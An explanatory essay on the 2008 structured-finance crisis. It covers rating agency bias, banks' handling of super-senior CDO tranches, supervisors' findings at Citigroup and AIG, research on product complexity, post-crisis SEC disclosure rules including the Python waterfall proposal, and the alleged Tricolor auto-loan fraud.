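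Griffin and Tang found a second gap, in the standard for AAA. Of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's published limit on the chance of default for that rating. Most met only the limit for AA. This gap mattered less than the first, adding about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share. Griffin and Tang calculate that with both gaps closed, the tranches sold as AAA would have been rated BBB on average and been worth $86 billion less in total.

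That calculation measures how far the agency departed from its own method, but it doesn't test the model's inputs. A buyer who had insisted on the model's result would still have received a rating based on the assumption that the BBB tranches were safe and only weakly correlated.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the assumptions of two departments in the same rating agency. One department rated new CDOs, while the other monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. The first department's assumptions were more favorable. Changes to the asset pool between the two departments' reports did not explain the difference, and CDOs with more favorable initial assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later.

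### Choosing the most generous rater

Even if every agency is honest, an issuer can inflate ratings by asking several agencies for one and publishing only the highest. Skreta and Veldkamp argue in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that this works only when assets are complex, because agencies agree about simple ones.

If two agencies rate an asset independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the higher rating will exceed the truth by 0.56σ on average. For a simple bond with a σ of a quarter of a rating step, an issuer who uses the higher rating gains about a seventh of a step, which is hardly worth the price of a second rating. For a CDO with a σ of two steps, the average gain is more than one step. A third agency raises it to 1.7 steps, so more competition makes the bias worse.

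This would explain why the bias appeared when it did. As Skreta and Veldkamp point out, issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias, but the assets later became more complex. If investors commissioned the ratings, the bias would shrink, but the market for ratings might then collapse. A buyer could also correct for the bias by deducting 0.56σ, but would need to know how many agencies the issuer had asked and how much those agencies usually disagreed.

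The evidence on CDOs fits this theory only in part. Standard & Poor's and Moody's each rated at least 85% of them, so for at least 70% the issuer published ratings from both. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, an empirical study of these ratings, found that AAA tranches with both ratings defaulted more often than those with only one. If selective publication had been the main problem, the tranches with a single rating should have done worse. The study also found that an agency raised its ratings above its model results when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Apparently issuers rarely had to reject a rating, because the possibility that they might was enough to make the agencies lenient. Complexity would still matter in that case, because an agency has more room to be generous when no one can say exactly what the right rating is.

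The Senate investigation found some evidence of this pressure inside the rating agencies. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* attributes the inaccurate ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's to the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and a shortage of staff and other resources. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the investigators that the company adopted only some of the improvements he suggested for its CDO model in 2005. He didn't think Moody's was getting these ratings wrong at the time, but he did think it was spending far too little on getting them right. MacKenzie reads the emails the Senate released as signs of both commercial pressure and some internal doubt.

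Because so many investors followed the same ratings, the agencies' corrections affected them all at once. Insurance Journal (2011) quotes the Senate report's conclusion that the mass downgrades beginning in July 2007 were perhaps the "immediate trigger" of the crisis.

Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, defended the agency before Congress in October 2008. He said that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that the SEC had found no sign that it had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the direct evidence was thin. The SEC had examined over two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's complaint that the model missed half of a deal's risk. Sharma also said that virtually no one had anticipated the housing collapse. That is a fair defense of a wrong forecast, but it doesn't explain why the agency's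 ratings were higher than its own model's results on the day it issued them.

### How banks came to treat super-senior tranches as riskless

The safest tranche of a CDO, the super-senior, often made up more than half of the deal. It typically paid only about 0.25% a year above the benchmark interest rate, because a higher payment would have left too little for the other tranches. Outside investors didn't want it at that rate, so the arranging banks kept most of it or insured it.

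A bank that keeps a tranche needs more than a rating: it needs a price for its accounts and a measure of risk for its internal limits. At Citigroup, the CDO desk set the price. Barnes (2010), a former risk officer at the bank, testified that the desk looked at the yields on similar AAA tranches that had recently been sold. As long as new tranches sold at the same yield, the old ones stayed at their original value, and Citigroup generally carried them at that value until the end of June 2007. The desk developed a pricing model only after the market for new CDOs froze and there were no new sales to use for comparison.

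Pricing by comparison also distorts the usual measure of risk. Value at risk, often calculated from recent price movements, estimates how much a position could lose on all but the very worst days. If the price has not moved for two years, the estimate is close to zero, however large the position. A bank that limits its traders by value at risk then lets them buy almost without limit.

UBS relied on value at risk, which the bank's 2008 report to its shareholders called "inappropriate" for these products, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Senior managers had not demanded risk assessments from the teams that bought subprime securities. In 2007 the bank's analysts were warning about subprime while its CDO and mortgage teams asked for higher limits. One division, which normally dealt in currencies and cash, held $25 billion to $30 billion of asset-backed securities,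 all rated AAA or AA. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reports that the division accounted for about 10% of the $18.7 billion that UBS had written down by the end of 2007.

UBS prepared this account itself, with help from outside law firms, so its criticisms of the bank are stronger evidence than the parts that might excuse the bank. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* notes that the auditor KPMG confirmed only that the account was a reasonable summary of a longer report to the Swiss supervisor.

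Citigroup's published figures reflect the same belief that the top tranches hardly counted. On October 15, 2007, it publicly reported $13 billion of subprime exposure, while its board saw a figure of $55 billion. In a list of questions to the bank, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission broke the larger figure into the same $13 billion, $16 billion of super-senior tranches, and $27 billion of "liquidity and par puts" (the parts add up to $56 billion because of rounding). A liquidity put was a promise to buy CDO securities back if investors no longer wanted them. The public figure left out the $43 billion of positions that the bank thought were nearly riskless. At 0.25% a year, $43 billion of super-senior exposure would earn about $108 million annually. MacKenzie puts Citigroup's eventual write-downs on CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities at $34.1 billion, AIG's at $33.2 billion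 and UBS's at $21.9 billion.

Even traders who expected mortgages to fail trusted super-senior tranches. A group at Morgan Stanley had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. Between September 2006 and January 2007, it also took on the risk of other banks' super-senior tranches, and lost $9 billion. It was right about the mortgages but did not foresee that every tranche of the CDOs built from BBB tranches would fail, including the super-senior ones.

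The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), a joint report by seven agencies from five countries, compared 11 large banks and securities firms. Those with large losses had kept super-senior tranches whose risks they didn't understand, and several discovered that their total subprime exposure was larger than they had first thought. Firms that avoided these problems shared information between departments and used several measures of risk. *Banks relied too much on ratings, supervisors say*, a news report on the findings, adds that the successful firms doubted the ratings and had their own experts analyze the underlying assets. They were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to test whether their valuation was right. This test costs little and needs no model, but it shows only what other buyers will pay,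 and in 2006 they would have paid nearly full price.

The supervisors questioned the firms in November 2007, when everyone knew who had lost money, so good results may have made a firm's methods look better than they were. With only 11 firms, luck could also explain part of the difference between them.

### What Citigroup's examiners saw

Supervisors can demand documents that investors never see, but at Citigroup several agencies divided the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2010) stressed to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the main bank it supervised held less than half of the group's assets. The SEC supervised the American securities firm, the British regulator supervised the one in London, and the Federal Reserve supervised several other parts. Each agency also depended on the bank's own reports, which could not show examiners the bank's total subprime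 exposure if the bank had not added it up.

In late 2005, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve spent two weeks reviewing Citibank's London business that traded default correlation. In an internal OCC note, *Citibank London Correlation Book*, Vourvoulias (2005) concluded that price risk was high and that changes in liquidity, pricing methods or models could "considerably impair results". This describes quite well what happened to the super-senior tranches two years later. But the note was about a different trading book, whose risk everyone recognized, and nobody seems to have asked the same questions about tranches that the bank regarded as safe.

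The examiners turned to those tranches after Citigroup announced its losses in November 2007. In a letter of February 14, 2008, the OCC (2008) reported on two examinations, one of the risk information that reached the board and one of how the bank valued its super-senior positions and liquidity puts. The first included a check on how Citigroup had responded to formal criticisms in three years of earlier letters and examination reports, so the OCC had been finding faults in its risk management for years before the losses. Columbia Journalism Review's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011) quotes the letter's findings that risk managers "had insufficient authority" and that the board "had no effective oversight role". Eight days after the letter, Citigroup's chief executive attested in the annual report that the bank had full control over its finances. Shareholders could not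 compare the two documents because the letter was confidential.

### What AIG's examiners saw

AIG owned a small savings bank, so its group-level supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings institutions. The OTS knew about the credit default swaps. In March 2006 it began a limited examination of AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold them, to gain "a more thorough understanding" of its business (Office of Thrift Supervision, *AIG Financial Products, Inc*, 2006). In a second review, which had a section on the super-senior swaps, the OTS found that managers provided adequate oversight and enough resources to evaluate market risk (Office of Thrift Supervision, 2007).

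Within 18 months, the OTS had told AIG's board the opposite. Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) quotes the letter, in which the OTS found "a material weakness" in AIG's oversight of how it valued the same swaps.

The examiners looked for the wrong risk. AIG had to pay for defaults only if a tranche defaulted, but its contracts also required it to hand over collateral if a tranche's market value fell or if the agencies downgraded AIG itself. It could therefore run out of cash while every tranche was still paying. Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, later told the Senate that his office had not fully assessed this risk and should accept some responsibility, according to a press report reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group.

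The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that by August 2008 an analyst had listed six concerns about AIG, including its swap losses, the collateral it had already posted, and the further collateral it would owe after a downgrade. This understanding came too late to help because AIG could no longer get out of the swaps cheaply, and the government had to rescue the company the following month.

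The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) defended itself in testimony in May 2010 by pointing out that AIG Financial Products was already in business when the agency became the group's supervisor in 2000. *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms* reports that the agency had also argued it could do little because credit derivatives were unregulated. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission agreed that deregulation was partly to blame. Insurance Journal explains that state insurance regulators were barred from regulating the swaps, although these closely resembled insurance. Peter Wallison, a dissenting member of the Commission, replied that it had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause of the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011).

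Weak legal powers can explain why the OTS didn't stop AIG from selling swaps, but not its favorable verdict of April 2007, because by then it had examined the unit twice and was free to criticize it. Similarly, Citigroup's examiners could have learned from fuller reports how large the super-senior positions were, but to see the danger they would also have needed to doubt the AAA rating. The evidence against that rating was in a rating agency's unpublished simulation and in mortgage files that the CDO analysts had never opened.

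## What complexity tells a buyer about quality

A buyer who can't analyze a product, and who doubts the raters and supervisors, can still quickly see how complicated it is from the length of the prospectus and the number of tranches. Whether he should count complexity against the product depends on why the seller made it complicated, and economists disagree about that.

### Complexity that helps the seller

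One theory is that complexity protects sellers from competition. When several banks offer much the same investment, customers will choose the cheapest if they can tell which it is. In a model by the economist Bruce Carlin (2009), sellers make prices hard to compare, so fewer customers are well informed and the rest overpay. Tougher competition leads to more complexity in the model, because sellers use it to win back lost profits.

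A buyer of a mortgage tranche has a different problem, because he can see the price but not the quality. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models this case. A seller makes a product that is either good or bad, and either simple or complex. The seller earns more from a bad product if the buyer accepts it. The buyer then examines the product, but he misjudges it more often if it is complex.

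Suppose the examination is wrong 10% of the time for a simple product and 40% of the time for a complex one, and that the buyer accepts a product if he thinks it is more likely to be good than bad. The table shows how often he accepts.

| Buyer's belief beforehand that the product is good | Good, simple | Good, complex | Bad, simple | Bad, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
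| 55% | 90% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

A trusting buyer, in the last row, accepts every complex product. Even if his examination goes badly, he is still 73% sure that the product is good, because he knows how unreliable the examination is. Both kinds of seller therefore choose complexity, and the seller of a good product does so to avoid a mistaken rejection. A distrustful buyer, in the first row, rejects every complex product, so both kinds of seller keep it simple. Complexity is bad news only in the middle row, where good products are simple and bad ones are complex. (The table ignores what the buyer infers from the complexity itself, which the full model includes.)

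In the full model, the seller also decides how often to make good products, and the result depends on the market:

- If demand rises, buyers become less choosy, and products get both worse and more complex.
- If the seller's interests move closer to the buyer's, products get better but also more complex, because buyers have good reason to trust him.
- If competition increases, products get better and simpler, which is the opposite of Carlin's result. A buyer who can easily go elsewhere is harder to satisfy.

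Adding a few honest sellers changes nothing at first, because the others exploit the extra trust by making bad products more often.

A buyer therefore needs to know why complexity is increasing. In this model, complexity that grows with demand is a bad sign about quality, and before 2008 investors were eager for AAA securities.

### Complexity that fits the buyer

A more favorable theory, from Allen and Gale (1988), is that an issuer splits the same assets into many securities so that each can go to the investor who values it most. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, for example, bought AAA tranches only if the mortgages behind them were below a certain size. Issuers often put these smaller mortgages into a separate loan group within the deal.

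Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, tested whether tailoring of this kind explains why issuers divided their pools into loan groups. If it does, the groups within a deal should differ widely. But a group's average credit score typically differed by only 7 points from its deal's average, compared with 21 points from the average for all groups issued that year. For the share of loans with little or no documentation, the gaps were 3 and 17 percentage points. Only loan size varied almost as much within deals as between them, as one would expect if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the main reason for separate groups.

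This test covers only the loan groups. Senior and junior tranches suit different investors even when the same loans back them, so some tailoring took place. But the average deal had 16 tranches, which is harder to explain.

Complexity could also be a harmless by-product of weak loans. An issuer with bad mortgages needs more elaborate protection to create a safe senior tranche. Complex deals would then contain worse loans, but their tranches would be no riskier than others with the same rating, so a buyer could ignore the complexity.

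### Opacity that keeps a market open

A market can even work better when nobody looks closely at what is for sale. Asriyan and colleagues cite Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2012) for a version of this idea in finance, in which good and bad examples of an asset can trade together because the asset discourages investigation. Pagano and Volpin (2012) describe issuers who keep their products opaque to draw unsophisticated investors into the market. Senior debt discourages investigation because there is usually little to find out about it, as in DeMarzo's model.

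A small example shows how such a market works and how it can fail. A tranche pays $100 if it is good and $50 if it is bad. Its owner needs cash, so anything he keeps is worth 3% less to him than to a buyer. He can find out whether the tranche is bad by spending $1 on analysis, but a buyer would have to spend $5 because he doesn't have the loan files.

At first, 1% of tranches are bad, so the average tranche is worth $99.50 and sells for that. An owner has no reason to check his tranche, because even a good one is worth only $97 to him and he would still sell it. A buyer who checked would avoid a $49.50 loss 1% of the time, which is worth about 50 cents, but checking costs $5. So everybody trades without knowing which tranches are bad.

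Then bad news about housing raises the share of bad tranches to 10%. The average tranche is now worth $95. An owner who knows that his tranche is good will keep it, since it is worth $97 to him. Checking costs him $1 and gives him a 90% chance of gaining $2, or $1.80 on average. Owners therefore check, and offer only the bad tranches for sale. Buyers realize this and pay no more than $50. They could do their own analysis, but it costs $5, and selling a good tranche to a buyer creates only $3 of value. Good tranches stop trading, as good cars do in Akerlof's market, although the average tranche has lost less than 5% of its value.

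If the analysis had cost the owner $2 instead of $1, he wouldn't have paid for it, and the tranches would have kept trading at $95. In this example, a more opaque product is better for both sides.

The argument assumes that the price is right on average. If everybody believes that 1% of tranches are bad when the true figure is 10%, buyers pay $99.50 for tranches worth $95 on average, and nobody has enough reason to check. Investors in AAA mortgage tranches were in roughly this position in 2006. The theory explains why a deal would contain a safe, opaque tranche, but not why it would contain 16 tranches or why more complex deals would perform worse.

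### Whether complex mortgage deals did worse

Ghent and colleagues collected data on 2,050 private-label deals from 1999 to 2007, mostly subprime. They measured complexity in five ways and combined the measures into an index. They counted a tranche as defaulted if it had lost principal by August 2013 or if a rating agency had cut it to about CCC+ or lower. By this definition, 37% of AAA tranches defaulted.

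The table shows how much more likely a AAA tranche was to default if its deal was one standard deviation more complex, compared with deals from the same year. The figures for the individual measures are the study's estimates multiplied by each measure's standard deviation.

| Measure of complexity | One standard deviation | Added chance of default, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Loan groups | 0.9 | 5.8 |
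| Tranches | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Pages in the prospectus supplement | 37 | 4.1 |
| Pages describing the loans | 17 | 3.2 |
| Pages describing the waterfall | 9 | 1.7 |
| Index of all five | 1 | 6.2 |

An increase of 6.2 percentage points on a base of 37% makes default 17% more likely. In the published version of the study, Valkanov and Ghent put the figure at 18% and report that securities in complex deals also had lower realized returns. Among tranches rated below AAA, most of which defaulted anyway, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

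Complexity would have been a useful but weak warning. A buyer who bought only deals one standard deviation simpler than average would still have seen about 31% of his AAA tranches default.

Investors received no extra yield for the added risk. With all ratings pooled, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with a yield about 0.01 percentage points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ghent and colleagues conclude that investors didn't understand that complex securities were riskier, and that issuers could therefore profit from complexity.

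The yields are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose an investor knew that complexity made default 17% more likely, but expected AAA tranches to default as rarely as AAA companies, 0.19% of the time over ten years. He would have put the added risk at about 0.03 percentage points over the decade. Even if every default meant a total loss, that would justify only about 0.003 percentage points a year in extra yield, too little for the study to detect. The study may therefore have found no premium simply because investors thought all AAA tranches were almost riskless.

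The rating agencies don't seem to have made up for this. In a 2014 version of the study, Valkanov and Ghent reported that the agencies were more lenient with complex deals.

### A late date, weak loans or the structure itself

Complex deals could have done worse for reasons other than complexity, most obviously timing. The average deal grew from 11 tranches in 1999 to 19 in 2006, while lending standards were falling, so any comparison across years would make complexity look harmful even if it wasn't. Ghent and colleagues avoid this by comparing deals from the same year. When they compared deals from the same quarter, using only 2004 to 2007, the effect for all ratings was still 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.7 in the main analysis.

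Weak loans are a harder explanation to rule out. The loans in complex deals were slightly worse. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity went with a foreclosure rate 0.56 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 15%. But among AAA tranches whose loans had the same foreclosure rate, the effect of complexity only fell from 6.2 to 6.1 percentage points. The effect should have fallen much further if complexity were just a by-product of weak loans.

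However, the foreclosure rate is a crude measure of how bad the loans were, because it doesn't include how much money each foreclosure lost or when the losses came. If the loans in complex deals were worse in these respects, the analysis would wrongly attribute their effect to complexity.

Ghent and colleagues suggest that the structure itself caused some of the damage, because complicated waterfalls can release cash to junior holders while the pool is doing well, making that cash unavailable to senior holders when losses arrive. They cite a press report about Carrington Capital Management, which serviced the loans in some deals and also owned the junior tranche. The company allegedly released millions of dollars to itself by changing the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date.

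This could hurt senior holders, but it's not clear how common it was. If it explained most of the effect, we would expect the length of the waterfall's description to predict default well, but it was the weakest of the five measures for AAA tranches. A direct test would have to compare the clauses rather than count pages.

In *Complexity and Loan Performance*, Furfine (2014) studied about 40,000 commercial mortgages, which are loans on offices, shops and other business property, in 334 deals. Between 2001 and 2007, the median pool tripled in size and the median number of AAA tranches doubled. Loans in more complex deals performed worse, but neither the price of the securities nor the share of the risk that the sellers kept reflected this.

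Furfine's result is about the loans in a deal, not the tranches that investors own. Ghent and colleagues point out that weak loans in complex deals are what one would expect if issuers used complexity to protect senior holders. Furfine's study therefore supports treating complexity as a sign of weak loans, but it can't show that complexity harmed anyone.

In a law review article, Brown uses the same market to argue against the view that securitization makes investments too complex to judge. He writes that loans in the $800 billion market for commercial mortgage securities had not suffered widespread defaults or shown evidence of fraud. Furfine's finding is compatible with this, because complex deals can do worse than simple ones in a market that does well overall. But a buyer can't infer from complexity alone that a product is bad, since commercial mortgage deals were also complex and their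 loans held up far better than subprime mortgages.

More recent European data also link simplicity to better loans. Billio, Dufour and colleagues (2023) found in *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities* that mortgage deals meeting the EU's criteria for "simple, transparent and standardised" securitizations had annual delinquency rates 0.77% lower. These deals had thinner junior tranches, but the better loans more than offset this.

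### Complex products for households

Investments sold to households allow a cleaner test, because many of them depend on the same stock index and differ only in the payment formula. Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, analyzed 53,541 of these "retail structured products", which banks sold in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. In 2007, the French bank Crédit Agricole raised over €2 billion by selling one of them, Jayanne 4. Its payout formula used the worst performer among four stock indices in some years and, in another part, an average of six-monthly readings. Over eight years, it earned investors 1.8% a year.

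The study's main measure of complexity is the number of features in the formula, such as a cap on gains or a clause that ends the product early. The average product had 2.5 features. Each additional feature was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher "headline rate", the best-case yearly return, which banks emphasized in their advertising.

More complex products had higher markups and lower returns. Célérier and Vallée estimated the bank's hidden markup on 141 products based on the Euro Stoxx 50 index by subtracting the estimated cost of hedging each product from its selling price. The markup averaged 0.76% a year, and each additional feature raised it by 0.34 percentage points a year, or about 1.7% of the investment over five years. Among 5,282 products that had matured, each additional feature was associated with a return 0.4 percentage points a year lower.

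The markup is better evidence than the realized returns. It doesn't depend on how the stock market did afterwards, and weak collateral can't explain it because the products share the same index. The main weakness of the markup evidence is that the 141 products come from just two months, July 2009 and October 2010. The realized returns cover far more products, but the study adjusts them only roughly for risk, and many of these products were exposed to the crash of 2008.

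Tailoring doesn't explain the pattern of sales very well either. Savings banks, whose customers tended to have lower incomes, sold more complex products than commercial banks. Products also became more complex when interest rates fell, which suggests that banks used complicated formulas to advertise returns that ordinary savings no longer offered.

Complex formulas may still benefit some households. Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2024) describes later work by Célérier, which finds that securities whose payoffs don't simply follow the market can encourage households to take more risk. A family that keeps all its money in a savings account could gain from this, if the markup doesn't use up the extra return.

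The buyer's experience also seems to matter a great deal. *Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) uses regulatory data on 43,223 products sold in Brazil, including who bought each one. Complex products returned 3.5 percentage points less than simple ones after adjusting for the issuer, seller, underlying asset and month. Investors who had never owned shares or derivatives bore most of this shortfall. In a simpler comparison, these investors earned 2.6 percentage points a year less on complex products than on simple ones, while experienced investors earned about 3.3 points more.

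Experienced investors were younger and less wealthy than inexperienced ones, and less likely to have a degree. Part of their advantage came from where they bought. Banks sold some products directly to customers and others through independent brokers, who offered products from several banks and had a reputation to protect. The poor returns on complex products were concentrated among those that banks sold directly, especially banks with little capital or many customer complaints. Even through brokers, only experienced investors earned a premium on complex products.

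## Giving evaluators more to check: loan data, disclosed reviews and computable payment rules

A long prospectus is a poor substitute for knowing what is in the loan files. In April 2010 the SEC proposed rules that would give buyers more of that information, and three months later Congress ordered several more rules in the Dodd-Frank Act. The table sorts the results by the step of evaluation they help with. In it, "private deals" are deals sold under exemptions such as Rule 144A, which banks used for CDOs before 2008.

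| Step | Rule | What the evaluator gets | Registered deals | Private deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Regulation AB II | Standardized data on each loan, and more time to read | Yes, for some types of asset | No |
| Reading the documents | Waterfall program | Payment rules as runnable code | Proposed, not adopted | Proposed, not adopted |
| Checking the loans | Rule 193 | The issuer's own review and its findings | Yes | No |
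| Checking the loans | Rule 15Ga-2 | Findings of any outside review | If rated | If rated |
| Relying on raters | Rule 17g-10 | The outside reviewer's signed account of its work | If rated | If rated |

### What the reviewers found

Before 2008, banks kept Clayton's findings to themselves. Rule 193 now requires the issuer of a registered deal to review the loans thoroughly enough to be reasonably sure that the prospectus describes them accurately. The issuer can check a sample and can hire someone else to do it, but it has to describe the review and disclose the findings. It also has to disclose how many loans depart from the stated guidelines and who decided to include them, so investors should now learn about waived loans.

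A buyer learns little from the waivers alone about the loans that nobody checked. To estimate how many of those loans are defective, the buyer also needs to know the failure rate in the sample and how the issuer chose the sample.

Rule 15Ga-2 also covers private deals. If a deal will be rated, the issuer or underwriter must file Form ABS-15G with the SEC at least five business days before the first sale. The form contains the findings and conclusions of any due diligence report the issuer or underwriter obtained from an outside firm, and anyone can read it on the SEC's website. Under Rule 17g-10, the outside firm also signs Form ABS Due Diligence-15E, which describes what it checked, how, and what it found. Form 15E goes to the agencies rating the deal, which publish it with the rating. In 2006 and 2007 the agencies could turn down Clayton's data. They can still ignore a reviewer's findings,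 but investors can now see that the agencies had those findings.

These rules don't set a minimum sample size, and an issuer that hires no reviewer for a private deal has no findings to file.

### Data on every loan, and an executive's signature

The SEC adopted Regulation AB II in August 2014. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, it requires loan-level data for deals based on residential mortgages, commercial mortgages, car loans, car leases or debt securities, and for re-securitizations. Issuers provide the data in the prospectus and keep updating it. They use XML, a format that gives every figure a label software can read. This spares analysts the retyping that Bartlett found investors in the bond insurers had to do. Issuers must also file a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale, whereas buyers during the boom often had only hours.

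The SEC also stopped requiring an investment-grade rating for "shelf registration", which lets an issuer register once and then sell a series of deals quickly. Now, among other conditions, the chief executive of the company that puts the loans into the deal must certify that the prospectus is accurate and that there is a reasonable basis to conclude that the deal is structured to produce the expected cash. Issuers worried that the SEC's original wording would amount to a guarantee that the loans would perform, so the SEC softened it (Alston & Bird, 2014), and the executive now also states that the certification is not a guarantee. Having to sign gives the executive a reason to ask questions before the sale, but an executive who believes a bad forecast can still sign in good faith.

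Another condition lets buyers get an independent review of the loans after the sale, which Nomura's investors had to sue for. If overdue loans exceed a level set in the contract and investors vote for a review, the reviewer checks whether the loans were what the seller promised.

These requirements do not cover most of the products that failed in 2008. Manatt's *SEC Issues Final Regulations on Asset-Backed Securities* notes that the final rule leaves out private placements, managed pools and synthetic securitizations. Goldman's ABACUS deal was both private and synthetic. In 2010 the SEC proposed requiring issuers of private deals to provide the same information as issuers of registered ones. It did not adopt the proposal but left it open for a later decision, according to Cadwalader's *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II*.

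An issuer that finds the requirements too demanding can therefore sell privately, and mortgage issuers have done so. Home loans prompted the reform, but no one has sold a registered private-label RMBS since 2013, so the loan-level rules for those loans have had almost nothing to apply to. In September 2025 the SEC published a concept release, which seeks comment without changing any rule, on whether its data requirements were keeping mortgage issuers out of the public market and how it might change them.

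### The waterfall as a program

The SEC's original proposal (2010) would also have made issuers file the waterfall as Python source code. Buyers could have downloaded the program and the loan data, entered their own forecasts and seen what each tranche would receive. An excerpt posted on a finance forum as *SEC requires Python for ABS deals* lists the forecasts they could have varied, including interest rates, default rates, the speed at which borrowers repay early, and the loss on each default.

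A few lines of code show the appeal of computable payment rules. In the pool of 100 mortgages of $1,000 each, $85,000 is owed to the senior tranche. Suppose each working mortgage brings in $6 of interest a month, and senior holders are due 0.5% a month but receive everything if the pool's value drops below 110% of what they are owed.

```python
def pay_interest(cash, pool, senior):
    due = 0.005 * senior
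    if pool < 1.10 * senior:
        return cash, 0         # all of it to senior holders
    return due, cash - due     # the rest to holders below them
```

If six mortgages have failed, the pool brings in $564, of which senior holders get $425 and the other holders get $139. If seven have failed, the pool is worth $93,000, which is below the limit of $93,500, and the other holders get nothing. A buyer reading the same clause in a prospectus could easily miss how close the limit was, or misread which balance it referred to, but he would find out by changing one number in the program.

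The SEC chose Python because anyone can use it for free, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *SEC Proposal*. Python programs are also readable text, and the SEC's filing system did not accept ready-to-run software. Asset Securitization Report's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles* describes the industry's comments on this part of the proposal as much shriller than those on the rest. ACT, a trade group for software developers, supported more transparency but objected to mandating a single language. A computer scientist who specialized in the formal definition of programming languages told the SEC in *Waterfall Computer Program* (2010) that the idea was excellent but Python met only some of an investor's requirements. ActiveState, a software company, supported the choice of Python.

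To model a CDO, a buyer would have to connect the CDO's program to a separate program for each security in its pool. This is much easier if all the programs are in the same language and take the same inputs, which weakens the complaint about a single language.

Intex, whose commercial program already did this job, was still opposing the idea in 2015. *Meeting with Representatives of Intex Solutions, Inc* (Cheng, 2015) records that the company met SEC staff that April to discuss it. The handouts included a paper by Ryan Bubb, a law professor, that presented the proposal as a case study in the need for better cost-benefit analysis. Intex had an obvious interest, since free official code would have competed with its product, but the objection has some merit. Large buyers already had coded waterfalls, and every issuer would have had to write and test a program and answer for its mistakes. Someone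 would also have had to decide whether the program or the contract prevailed when they differed.

Computable payment rules would mainly have helped smaller buyers, who could have run scenarios without paying for Intex. The rules would not have helped them choose a default rate, which buyers in 2006 got wrong even when they had the software.

The SEC never rejected the program outright. Mondaq's *Regulation AB II* reports that the SEC promised in 2011 to deal with it separately, then adopted the other rules in 2014 without it, again leaving the proposal open. This account explains how the SEC deferred the program better than it explains why.

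### Whether loan-level data improved anything

The best-known evidence on lending comes from Europe. From January 2013, the European Central Bank required banks that wanted to borrow against their securitizations to report on every loan in a standard template. *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) found that the securitized loans banks made under this regime were less likely to default than earlier ones. Borrowers also fell behind by smaller amounts and for fewer days, and banks lost less when a loan did default. The result is plausible, because banks have a reason to lend more carefully when they know outsiders will see each loan. But the euro area was also recovering from a debt crisis in these years, so the effect of the templates is hard to separate completely from that of a better economy.

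The US requirement took effect in November 2016. Neilson, Ryan and colleagues (2022), in *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities*, compared deals that had to publish loan-level data with deals that didn't, before and after that date. They found that investors relied less on credit ratings once they had the data, as the SEC had hoped. This suggests that at least some investors were reading the files. It doesn't establish that the new prices were right, and no housing crash tested them in the years after 2016.

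Both studies are about the effect of publishing data that were presumably mostly true, so they provide little evidence about lenders who make the data up.

### Tricolor

Tricolor was a Texas company that sold used cars on credit, mainly to people with little or no credit history. It filed for liquidation on September 10, 2025. Lenders to a company like this usually have plenty of data, so its collapse is a useful test of whether more data helps evaluators.

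Tricolor funded new loans with "warehouse" credit lines from banks, pledging the loans as security. When it had enough loans, it moved them into a trust, which sold notes to investors and used the money to pay down the credit lines. Each loan was supposed to back one debt at a time. According to Banking Dive, investors allege that Tricolor pledged the same car loan to several banks and often kept doing so after selling the loan into a securitization. A company that pledges a $17,000 loan twice, borrowing 80% of its value each time, raises $27,200.

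In *CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion. The alleged $800 million gap consisted of loans pledged more than once and nearly worthless loans with altered data. The SEC brought a civil case in August 2026, alleging in *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026) that Tricolor told investors the loans were free of other claims and made defaulted loans look current so they could go into the pools. Investors were still owed more than $945 million.

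A forensic analysis for the bankruptcy trustee gives the most detailed count. Hogan Lovells' *Colorblind?*, a law firm's summary of a suit by investors, reports these figures for the loans that went into the trusts:

| Problem | Loans | Reported value | Share of the $2.2 billion the trusts paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged more than once | 31,408 | $548 million | 25% |
| Entirely fictitious | 6,960 | $135 million | 6% |

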